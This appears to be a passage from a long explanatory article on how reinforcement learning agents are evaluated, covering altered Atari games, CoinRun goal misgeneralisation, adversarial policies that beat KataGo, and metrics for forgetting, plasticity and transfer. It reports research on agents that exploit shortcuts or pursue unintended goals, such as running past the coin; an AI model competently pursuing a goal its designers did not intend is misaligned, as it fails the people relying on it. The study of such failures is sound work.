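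*Object-centred* agents, which work from the objects on the screen rather than the raw image, also lost less performance. Colour changes barely affected most of them. In Boxing with a red boxer, an agent that saw only the objects, with the background masked out, went from 94 to 80, while the ordinary PPO agent dropped from 99 to −1. The readable decision-tree agents lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But many object-centred agents still failed when the gameplay changed. In Freeway, the masked agent fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

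### How to measure the loss

A drop of 34 points means something different in Pong than in Space Invaders. The researchers therefore used a relative measure called *performance change*. Let $L$ be the agent's lead over random play, meaning its own score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. Then

$$PC = \frac{L_{\text{modified}} - L_{\text{original}}}{|L_{\text{original}}|}$$

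A value of 0 means no change. At −100% the agent does no better than random play, and at +100% its lead over random play has doubled. Random play averages −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so DQN's lead shrinks from 39.6 points to 5.6, a performance change of −86%. The change is −10% for IMPALA and +55% for the human players.

These percentages don't show how well anyone played initially. The human improvement in Pong is only three points, and DQN's score after its collapse is about the same as people's average score in the ordinary game. The measure also gives strange results when a player starts near the level of random play. In Boxing, people did worse than random play both before and after the colour change, but the formula gives them an improvement of 53%.

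Changes in scoring can also distort performance change. In the altered version of Asterix, random play earns more than nine times as much as before, so the objects are probably worth more points. IMPALA's performance change in this game is about +7,000%. Subtracting the new random score removes the points expected from random play, but it doesn't put the agent's remaining points back on the old scale. Performance change is therefore easiest to interpret when both versions award points in the same way and the raw scores are reported with it.

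GS and colleagues, whose combined success rate for safety and task completion appeared earlier, propose a measure for gradual changes. They add noise of strength $\sigma_s$ to what the agent observes and noise of strength $\sigma_a$ to the actions it takes:

$$\tilde{s}_t = f_s(s_t; \sigma_s), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = f_a(\pi(\tilde{s}_t); \sigma_a)$$

The evaluator tests the policy at every point on a grid of the two strengths. At each point, the upper bound on the failure rate either stays below the buyer's limit or exceeds it, and the points that pass form a map of the conditions in which the buyer can use the policy. The evaluator can also calculate a lower bound on the mean return at each point. If returns lie between $a$ and $b$, and the mean over $N$ episodes is $\hat{\mu}$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true mean is at least

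$$\hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With returns between 0 and 100, 115 episodes and 90% confidence, the true mean is at most about 10 points below the measured one.

Such a map is useful for a robot with a worn wheel or a dirty camera. It probably wouldn't reveal the Pong shortcut, because small errors in the observed positions still leave the opponent's paddle close to the height of the ball. Finding that shortcut required deliberately changing the one feature the agent relied on.

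### Is it fair to change the game?

One objection is that nobody trained these agents for the altered games. An engineer who optimises a program for standard Pong has no reason to expect it to play another version, and a poor score on that version may only show that it is harder.

How far the objection goes depends on the claim. Making the opponent stand still is irrelevant to the claim that DQN averages 19 points in standard Pong, but it is a reasonable check on the claim that DQN has learned to return a ball. DQN's developers described this broader aim in 2015, writing that agents must use past experience to "generalize" to new situations.

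Most of the changes make the games easier, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' lower scores. If an agent had learned to cross roads, stopping the cars would help it. People generally did better in the altered games after very little practice, which supports the view that the games became easier. But the comparison favours people in some ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies were frozen. They were also beginners who were probably still improving, and the study had no control group that continued with the original game. The researchers chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people were expected to cope, so "10 of 15" does not estimate how often a random change would hurt an agent. Some changes in the larger set did no harm. PPO scored 413 in Breakout with all the blocks coloured red,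 against 391 in the original, and DQN's score in Star Gunner rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when some of the enemies stopped moving.

A better way to test the reply is to train new agents on the altered games. If they do well, the changes haven't made the games too hard for the algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in their 2024 *HackAtari* paper, training each agent for 10 million frames.

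| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
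| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first six rows, PPO could learn the altered game about as well as the original or better, so difficulty can't explain the drop in the middle column. The agents had learned something that worked in the original game but did not carry over to the altered one.

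In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the easier version, while human players averaged 12,200 and 50,000. In standard Kangaroo, an agent can collect plenty of points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Without monkeys, it has to climb to the top to rescue the young kangaroo, and an agent that never gets there by chance never receives a reward to learn from. Removing the enemies therefore makes the game easier for someone who knows where to go, but much harder for a program that needs points along the way. The zeros show that PPO never learned to finish the level, but they are poor evidence that it relied on a shortcut, since it had maximised the points on offer. This variation of Kangaroo is one of the 15 in the human comparison.

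So the objection fails for Pong and several other games but holds for a few. The result for Pong is the most convincing, because the altered game was learnable, people found it slightly easier, and the researchers could identify the shortcut and remove it. A fall in score alone would have been weaker evidence, because it shows that the old policy doesn't work in the new game, but not why. It also doesn't show whether the agent could revise what it had learned with practice, which requires a different kind of test.

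### Skills that survive and serve the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a changed environment while its skills remain intact. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure *overfitting*, in which an agent does well on the levels it trained on and worse on new ones. The software can generate as many levels as the researchers want, so they can train on one set, $L_{\text{train}}$, and test on another, $L_{\text{new}}$. The difference in expected return is the generalisation gap:

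$$\text{gap} = J_{L_{\text{train}}}(\pi) - J_{L_{\text{new}}}(\pi)$$

A large gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels suggests that it has memorised the training levels. If the gap is small, the agent may still be relying on a shortcut that works on every level the software generates. In standard CoinRun, the agent always starts on the left and the coin is always at the far right, so running to the right end earns the full reward on every level.

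Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the right end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent earns a low reward in the new environment because it competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

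The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, so an agent that falls into the lava scores 0, and so does one that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin. Because return doesn't distinguish these two failures, Langosco and colleagues counted the outcomes separately. They recorded how often agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often they reached the end without the coin on altered levels.

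Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, whichever it may be, and the other is that it comes from a mechanism that pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average over such paths,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

The left-hand side is the average probability of the path across the possible goals, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The right-hand side is the same kind of average over mechanisms. Langosco and colleagues calculated both for a small grid world. For the larger games, they proposed a plausible goal, such as "move right", and checked whether it fitted the agents' behaviour.

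A success rate can also make it look as if an agent has partly learned a skill when it hasn't. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. The standard agent mostly ran into coins that happened to be in its way, and its small advantage may only reflect being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

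Langosco and colleagues found other unintended goals in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept running there after the cheese was moved. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake. In a third maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys delayed rewards without changing the episode's total, so the undiscounted return would not have shown this habit.

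More varied training helps if it varies the feature that the agent would otherwise rely on. The agents in CoinRun had already seen many different levels, all with the coin in the same place. Putting the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could handle coins anywhere in the level after training with coins placed at random in the last 20% of the level. In the maze, by contrast, the agents relied on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Nobody can randomise every feature of an environment, and designers may not know in advance which ones matter.

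### Go programs and opponents that search for weaknesses

The objection about altered games doesn't apply to the strongest example of a brittle skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) left the rules, board and scoring of Go unchanged and trained an opponent, or *adversary*, specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won by steering games into a rare circular pattern of stones that KataGo misjudged.

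KataGo's strength had been measured against opponents that weren't looking for this weakness. Write $w(\pi, o)$ for a program's chance of beating opponent $o$, and $P(o)$ for how often it meets that opponent. The usual score is the average on the left, while an adversary tries to find the minimum on the right:

$$\sum_o P(o)\, w(\pi, o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_o w(\pi, o)$$

A program that always beats 999 of 1,000 equally common opponents and always loses to the last has an average win rate of 99.9% and a minimum of 0%. The average describes its strength well against ordinary opponents, but not if someone can find the last opponent and choose it every time.

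KataGo's developers responded quickly, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the circular pattern. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary, but when the researchers trained the adversary further, it began to win again. The retraining took more computing power than attacking an undefended program, so the researchers thought much more defensive training might eventually make an attack impractical.

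*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested versions of KataGo with more of this training. A new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 by exploiting a different weakness, which led KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly. KataGo examined 512 positions before each move in those games, and the attack worked less well when KataGo examined more. A human expert could copy the attacks, so they did not require a computer's precision. Defending against one known weakness had not made the skill robust in general.

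### Newer and pretrained agents

Most of the evidence so far, including the most recent Atari results, comes from agents that learned a single game from scratch. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a large part of the Atari collection so that researchers can edit the rules directly and train agents much faster. Researchers could already use HackAtari to stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, and with the new software they can also move the ladders.

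PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games performed worse under most of the alterations tested, including simplifications and changes that only replaced the images of objects. Because the games run on new code, an oddity of the old memory edits can't explain these losses. But the work comes largely from the same group in Darmstadt as the earlier Atari studies, and PPO dates from 2017, so this is not an independent replication or a test of the newest methods.

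Delfosse and colleagues also support part of the fairness objection, warning that some alterations change the goal or the best strategy and so make the comparison ambiguous. They recommend reporting separate results for changes to visuals, game mechanics and reward, for simplifications, and for harder versions.

Pretrained agents might behave differently. A vision-language model is trained on huge collections of text and images, and may have learned from them that the aim in Pong is to return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using their software to test whether such knowledge helps in altered games, but their own agents were not pretrained.

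The nearest evidence comes from *Where It Breaks* (2026), which describes a vision-language agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Pac-Man by choosing a direction from each screenshot. The agent did well on the game seeds it had trained on but worse on new ones. This is consistent with shortcuts tied to particular mazes, but the agent also had trouble reading the screen and explored too little, and its training on the later stages had not converged after five or six days. The result shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee robust play, but not that this agent relied on a shortcut.

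High scores from pretrained models on the original Atari games would not show that their skills are robust either, and those scores depend on the instructions as well as the model. In *AtariBench* (2026), telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it had three lives and should above all avoid being hit raised its average reward from 177.9 to 195.4. A robustness test for such an agent therefore has to change the game without changing the instructions, and should also try different instructions on the same game.

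## Does the score show whether old abilities survive and new ones can still be learned?

The Atari studies froze each agent before changing its game. A continual learner keeps training, and each new task changes the network it uses for the old ones. If a household robot learns to fetch cups in March and fold towels in May, its towel-folding score in June doesn't show whether it can still fetch cups or learn anything else. *Forgetting* is the fall in an agent's score on a task after it has learned other tasks, and *plasticity* is its ability to keep learning new things.

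### The performance matrix

Evaluators measure forgetting by testing the agent on all its tasks after each stage of training. The results form a *performance matrix*, in which $R(i,j)$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses success rates or rescaled returns as scores, so every entry lies between 0 and 1.

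Suppose agents C and D both learn to fetch cups, then to load a dishwasher, then to fold towels.

| Agent | Tested after training on | Cups | Dishwasher | Towels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cups | 0.6 | | |
| C | Dishwasher | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| C | Towels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | Cups | 0.9 | | |
| D | Dishwasher | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| D | Towels | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The blank cells would hold scores on tasks the agent has not yet practised. Some researchers use these scores to measure forward transfer, the help that earlier learning gives to a later task.

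With $N$ tasks, the final average is the mean of an agent's bottom row:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(N,j)$$

It is 0.6 for both agents. The average score just after learning comes from the diagonal, where each task meets its own training stage:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(j,j)$$

This is 0.6 for C and 0.9 for D. Average forgetting is the mean fall from the diagonal to the bottom row. It leaves out the last task, which the agent has had no time to forget:

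$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left[R(j,j) - R(N,j)\right]$$

C has forgotten nothing. D has lost 0.5 on cups and 0.4 on the dishwasher, so its average forgetting is 0.45.

Every final score equals the score just after learning minus the fall since then. Averaging that over all $N$ tasks gives

$$A = L - \frac{N-1}{N}F$$

For D this is 0.9 − (2/3 × 0.45) = 0.6. The final average alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that learns modestly and keeps everything from one that learns well and loses half of it. If D's owner can save a copy of the network after each stage and load the right copy for each task, D performs every task at 0.9, but saved copies wouldn't improve C's performance.

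*Backward transfer* is $F$ with the sign reversed, so D's is −0.45. It is positive when later training improves an earlier task, as when practice with towels makes the robot better at gripping cups. Pan and colleagues count such a gain as zero forgetting. If the cup score falls by 0.2 and the dishwasher score rises by 0.2, backward transfer is 0, but average forgetting under their rule is 0.1. Other researchers measure the fall from the agent's best score on the task. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) divides by all $N$ tasks, which would turn D's 0.45 into 0.30. Forgetting scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

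### Agents with nothing to forget

An agent that scored 0.05 on a task just after training can lose at most 0.05. This *floor effect* makes poor learners look as if they remember well. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, propose reporting three more numbers to expose it. They set a threshold $\tau_j$ for each task, normally 90% of the best success rate that agents reach when they train on that task alone. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which the agent reached the threshold just after training. *Threshold retention* is the share on which it reaches the threshold at the end. *Normalised backward transfer* counts only the set $E$ of tasks that the agent learned to the threshold, and expresses each change as a fraction of the score just after learning:

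$$\text{nBWT} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E}\frac{R(N,j) - R(j,j)}{R(j,j)}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, C learned none of its tasks, so its normalised backward transfer is undefined. D learned all three, lost an average of half its score on cups and the dishwasher, and still passes on towels. With a threshold of 0.5, C learned and kept all its tasks, while D still passes on two of three. As with single episodes, which agent looks better depends on the threshold.

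Lillo and Cheney tested ten methods on a sequence of five small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Each agent went through the sequence twice, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

| Method | Backward transfer | Coverage | Normalised backward transfer | Threshold retention | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fourier features | −0.101 | 9% | −0.212 | 1% | 0.388 |
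| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.014 | 41% | −0.021 | 5% | 0.487 |
| Plain sequential training | −0.262 | 37% | −0.695 | 14% | 0.588 |
| TeLAPA | −0.303 | 50% | −0.629 | 25% | 0.706 |

Agents with deep Fourier features, a change to the network's units that should help it keep learning, learned only 9% of the tasks. Even after normalising, their forgetting score can mislead readers who overlook this, because −0.212 suggests only a third as much forgetting as the −0.629 for TeLAPA, Lillo and Cheney's own method. The figures for elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, are hard to reconcile. Its agents learned 41% of the tasks and lost almost nothing, yet they later passed only 5% of them. Perhaps many of their scores had only just reached the threshold.

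TeLAPA has the worst backward transfer of all ten methods but the highest mean success rate. It stores a few hundred varied policies per task and starts each task from a promising one. When a task returned, its agents needed about 3.4 million steps to reach the threshold, compared with 6.6 million for plain sequential training. The margins of error are about 2 million steps either way, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Relearning time is still a useful addition to the matrix, because an agent whose score has dropped to zero may recover with ten minutes of practice or may have to relearn the task from scratch.

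### Losses that come and go

The matrix records scores only at the end of each training stage. Suppose D's cup score fell from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through the dishwasher training, then recovered to 0.7 by the end. The matrix would look the same as if the score had never fallen below 0.7, even though the robot was dropping nearly every cup for a while.

Alyahya and colleagues therefore test their agents on all tasks throughout training. Their *average minimum* takes the lowest score on each earlier task at any test since the agent learned it, and averages these minima. *Worst-case accuracy* combines this with the score on the current task. At the end of $N$ tasks it is

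$$\text{WC} = \frac{1}{N}R(N,N) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\min_{t > t_j} R_t(j)$$

where $R_t(j)$ is the score on task $j$ at time $t$, and $t_j$ is the end of training on that task. Without the temporary drop, D's minima are 0.4 and 0.5, and its worst-case accuracy is 0.6, the same as C's. With the drop, the minima are 0.1 and 0.5, and worst-case accuracy falls to 0.5.

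In Alyahya and colleagues' experiments, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means the level their method reached when trained on one task alone. They compared three agents with equal amounts of memory for past experience. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, and its memory holds only recent experience. ARROW is the same agent, except that half of its memory holds a random sample of all its past experience. TES-SAC learns without a model. All three trained on six versions of CoinRun, which differed mainly in their graphics, and went through the set twice.

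| Agent | Final average | Average minimum | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARROW | 1.158 | 0.800 | 0.783 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.535 | −0.126 | 0.041 |
| TES-SAC | 0.758 | 0.414 | 0.516 |

In medians over five seeds, DreamerV3 finished at about half the single-task level, but at its lowest points it had averaged slightly worse than random play on games it had already learned. Noise also affects a minimum, because the lowest of many uncertain measurements tends to be below the true score. Alyahya and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's low minima to its very variable results, so the figure mixes forgetting with general instability, two problems that may need different remedies.

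Their Atari results contain another floor effect. On six games in reverse order, TES-SAC had the lowest forgetting score, 0.217 against 0.264 for ARROW and 0.893 for DreamerV3. But it had little to forget because it had hardly learned the games, and its final average was −0.014, compared with 0.811 for ARROW.

The usual forgetting score also treats tasks unequally. By the end of a single pass through six games, the agent has trained on five others since the first game but only one since the fifth. Alyahya and colleagues correct this by going through the sequence twice. They compare the score at the end of a game's first visit with the score just before its second, when the agent has trained on all five other games. By this measure, forgetting on Atari was 1.121 for DreamerV3 and 0.081 for ARROW.

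In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) argue for more than two passes, because repetition may make forgetting worse or reveal a resistance to forgetting that can't be seen in a single pass. They also measure temporary losses separately for each stage of training. Their *final transfer* is the change in a task's score from before a stage to after it, divided by the best score on that task. Their *worst transfer* replaces the score after the stage with the lowest score during it. For cups in D's dishwasher stage, final transfer would be (0.7 − 0.9) / 0.9, or −0.22, and worst transfer would be (0.1 − 0.9) / 0.9, or −0.89.

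### Agents that stop learning

An agent can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn. If the diagonal of its matrix is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, the agent may be losing plasticity, or the later tasks may be harder. To find out which, researchers give the agent tasks of equal difficulty or compare it with an agent trained from scratch.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, on a fixed sequence of Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and then started the sequence again, in experiments that ran for up to 50 days. Each time it returned to a game, it usually learned more slowly and finished with a lower score than before. In some games it eventually stopped improving.

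Forgetting alone can't explain this. An agent that forgot everything between visits but kept its ability to learn would repeat its first visit each time, starting low and climbing to the same level. Rainbow did worse than that. Abbas and colleagues copied Rainbow's first-visit results forward instead of training such a forgetful agent, which is reasonable because a reset agent would face the same game with the same budget. They averaged only five runs and present the results as showing that the failure can happen, not that it always will. When they changed the rules within one game instead of switching games, they found clear losses in Breakout and in only one version of Space Invaders, but not in Freeway, where the agent improved on its earlier visits.

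The network's weights also changed less with each visit to the game Alien, even though its prediction errors remained large. Fewer and fewer of its units were active, and an inactive unit of this kind passes no learning signal to the weights that feed it, so the network was losing its ability to correct those errors.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported the same problem in image recognition and in walking robots. They created thousands of equally difficult image tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. Standard networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did no better than a simple linear model.

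The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot, an "ant" that earned rewards for moving forward efficiently. They changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, so the ant had to keep adjusting its gait. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Even on an unchanging floor, the agent's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from. A researcher who stopped the experiment at 3 million steps would have reported a good expected return and seen no sign of the later collapse.

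Dohare and colleagues largely prevented plasticity loss by combining a slight penalty on large weights with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random values. Plasticity loss therefore comes from common training methods and is not inevitable in neural networks.

### Finding out why a score has stopped rising

Suppose the fetching robot's return has stayed at 4.4 for a month. Its network may have lost plasticity, the robot may never try the actions that would raise its return, or 4.4 may be the highest return any agent could get in that flat. The learning curve looks the same in all three cases. Resetting the whole network would restore its plasticity, but it would also erase the robot's skills and change what it experiences next, so a comparison of returns before and after the reset would be hard to interpret.

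*Plasticity injection*, which Nikishin and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), avoids this problem. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of the part of the network that the researchers want to renew, they replace it with

$$f_\theta(x) + f_{\phi}(x) - f_{\phi_0}(x)$$

One method freezes the old weights $\theta$ and adds two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised network. It freezes one copy, with weights $\phi_0$, and trains the other, with weights $\phi$. At first $\phi$ equals $\phi_0$, so the copies' contributions cancel and the agent behaves exactly as before. From then on, training changes only the new weights $\phi$, and the number of trainable weights stays the same as before.

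If the agent's score rises after researchers renew part of its network, while an untouched copy's score stays flat, lost plasticity was probably holding the agent back. If neither improves, the researchers should look first at exploration or the limits of the task. In the version of Kangaroo without monkeys, for example, PPO never found a reward, so an agent with fresh weights would have had nothing to learn from. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the problem may lie in a part of the network that the researchers did not renew.

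*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that link loss of plasticity to dormant units, to the curvature of the error that training tries to reduce, and to *churn* (unintended changes in the network's outputs for situations outside the current training batch). Lillo and Cheney conclude that no single mechanism fully explains how the loss begins. They judge plasticity by how quickly an agent learns or relearns a task.

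They also found that the policy with the highest score on an old task is often not the best starting point for a new one. In 35.5% of the task pairs they examined, another stored policy that was good enough on the old task did better on the new task after brief practice. Some of this advantage comes from comparing one policy with the best of many, because when results are noisy, the best of many will often come out ahead by luck. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a high return as a sign that an agent will learn a new task well.

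### Pretrained robot models that forget little

Most of these results come from small networks that started with random weights. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested *vision-language-action models*, large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models learn from large collections of images, text and robot recordings before reinforcement learning begins.

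The main experiments used a model with seven billion weights and three sets of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a carton of milk in a basket. The researchers first gave the model some demonstrations so that it could already succeed part of the time. It then practised five tasks in turn, for 5,120 or 10,240 episodes each. It was rewarded only for success and had no access to earlier tasks. No step was designed to protect old abilities. After training, the researchers tested the model on all five tasks and on five similar ones it had never practised. They repeated each experiment with three seeds.

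| Task set | Before training | Final average | Average forgetting | Trained on all five tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls in different places | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 85.8% |
| Different objects | 55.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 points | 95.7% |
| Longer jobs | 83.0% | 89.8% | −2.4 points | 90.5% |

Forgetting was close to zero, and on the longer jobs later training slightly improved performance on earlier tasks. Success on the unpractised tasks also rose, by 3 to 6 points. Six methods designed for continual learning did no better on the final average, and elastic weight consolidation did much worse on the bowl tasks, at 66.1%. It forgot only 0.7 points, so its low score came from learning the tasks less well. Forgetting also stayed low when Hu and colleagues changed the lighting, the camera position and the order of the tasks, used two other models, or trained on a sequence of 30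 tasks.

To find the cause, they removed one ingredient at a time on the bowl tasks. This table's scores just after learning follow from the equation that links $A$, $L$ and $F$.

| Version | Before training | Just after learning each task | Final average | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 56.9% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Copying demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 92.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
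| Training all weights | 56.9% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 40.9 points |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 66.8% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 11.4 points |

The model that copied demonstrations is a real counterpart of agent D. It learned each task better than the original method did, then lost nearly all of what it had learned. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which can pull the model towards actions it would almost never have chosen, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions it already takes. The original method also trains only about 100 million added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, which limits the damage to any one layer. The model's size seems to help too, because a large network can change more without disturbing its existing abilities.

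The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 points badly understates its loss, since its success rate fell from 66.8% to 13.1%. The formula counts only losses that occur after the agent has trained on a task, and most of the loss here came earlier. Success on a task fell by an average of 63 points between the start of the experiment and the start of training on that task. A pretrained agent's performance matrix therefore needs an extra row at the top, with the scores from the start of the experiment.

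These results are good evidence that severe forgetting is not inevitable, but the conditions were favourable. The experiments were all in simulation, and the tasks within each set were closely related. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models already had some success, with starting averages between 19% and 83%, so the models were refining abilities more than acquiring them. The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term plasticity. Thirty tasks is a long sequence for a robot model, but Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks, and some of those networks improved before they declined.

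## Does a rising score show that earlier skills are being reused?

Suppose the household robot has learned to fetch cups, load a dishwasher and fold towels, and now practises laying a table. After ten hours it succeeds at every attempt. Its skill at gripping cups may have helped, or it may have learned the whole job from scratch. The final score is the same either way. To tell whether the earlier learning helped, we have to compare the robot with a *fresh learner*, an otherwise identical agent that has learned none of the earlier tasks.

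### Comparing an experienced learner with a fresh one

Suppose the fresh robot's success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the ten hours, while the experienced robot's climbs from 0.4 to 1. Both make one attempt an hour and earn a reward of 1 for each success. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes several ways to express the difference.

| Measure | Experienced robot | Fresh robot | Benefit |
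|---|---|---|---|
| Head start: success rate before practice | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Time to reach a threshold of 0.7 | 5 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Final level | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total reward: area under the learning curve | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Each measure has a weakness. The head start leaves out everything that happens once practice begins. The final level doesn't reflect the time saved, and it can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving. The time saved depends on the threshold. It is four hours at 0.4 but 40 minutes at 0.9. Total reward depends on how long the test lasts, because a slow learner that ends slightly higher will eventually overtake a fast one.

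Taylor and Stone also define a *transfer ratio*, the gain in total reward divided by the fresh learner's total. Here it is (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4. If the designers gave both robots an extra point for every attempt, the totals would rise to 17 and 15 and the ratio would fall to 0.13, although neither robot had changed. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend reporting several measures together.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count the time spent on the earlier tasks. If these took 30 hours, the experienced robot needed a total of 35 hours to reach 0.7, five times as long as the fresh one. Evaluators should use this total if the owner set the earlier tasks only as preparation for laying tables. If the owner wanted clean dishes and folded towels anyway, the robot would have spent the 30 hours regardless, so they should not count. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey relied on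 a person to choose the preparatory tasks, yet their developers did not count the preparation time.

### Forward transfer in Continual World

Many benchmarks for continual learners now measure forward transfer with a formula used by Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*. Let $p_i(t)$ be the success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, and let practice on that task last $\Delta$ steps. The normalised area under the learning curve is the average success rate during practice:

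$$\text{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{(i-1)\Delta}^{i\Delta} p_i(t)\,dt$$

If $\text{AUC}_{\text{fresh}}$ is the same quantity for a fresh learner, forward transfer is

$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_{\text{fresh}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The experienced robot's area is 0.7 and the fresh robot's is 0.5, so forward transfer is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The experienced robot achieved 40% of the largest possible gain over the fresh one. This equals the transfer ratio only because the fresh robot's area is 0.5. With areas of 0.9 and 0.8, forward transfer would be 0.5 and the ratio 0.125.

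Forward transfer can't exceed 1, but it can fall below −1. If an experienced learner has an area of 0.4 and a fresh learner has 0.8, the score is −2, so one bad task can cancel several good ones in an average. The score also depends on how well the researchers tuned the fresh learner, since a poorly tuned one makes transfer look better.

Pan and colleagues warn against confusing this formula with others that have similar names. Scores from the blank cells of the performance matrix, for example, measure only the head start. Some researchers subtract the score before practice from the score after it. That method gives the experienced robot 0.6 and the fresh one 1, so a useful head start lowers the result.

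Wołczyk and colleagues built their benchmark from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They picked ten that an agent could learn in a million steps, but not too easily, such as using a hammer, closing a tap, pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg. The agent receives the coordinates of its gripper and nearby objects instead of camera images, which reduces the computation needed. The CW10 sequence contains each task once, and the main sequence, CW20, goes through the same ten tasks twice. Shorter sequences of three tasks are used for quick experiments.

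To find out how much transfer to expect, the researchers trained an agent on one task and then on another, for every pair of the ten tasks. The resulting *transfer matrix* has few negative entries, all of them small. Transfer depended more on the second task than on the first. For example, the agent learned to unplug the peg faster after training on almost any other task, which suggests that it carried over something general about moving the arm rather than one particular skill.

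Some agents gained surprisingly little even when the second task was the same as the first. Between tasks, the training software emptied the agent's memory of past experience. The agent then learned from random movements, which damaged a policy that already worked. Transfer improved when the researchers kept the memory or let the agent explore with its current policy.

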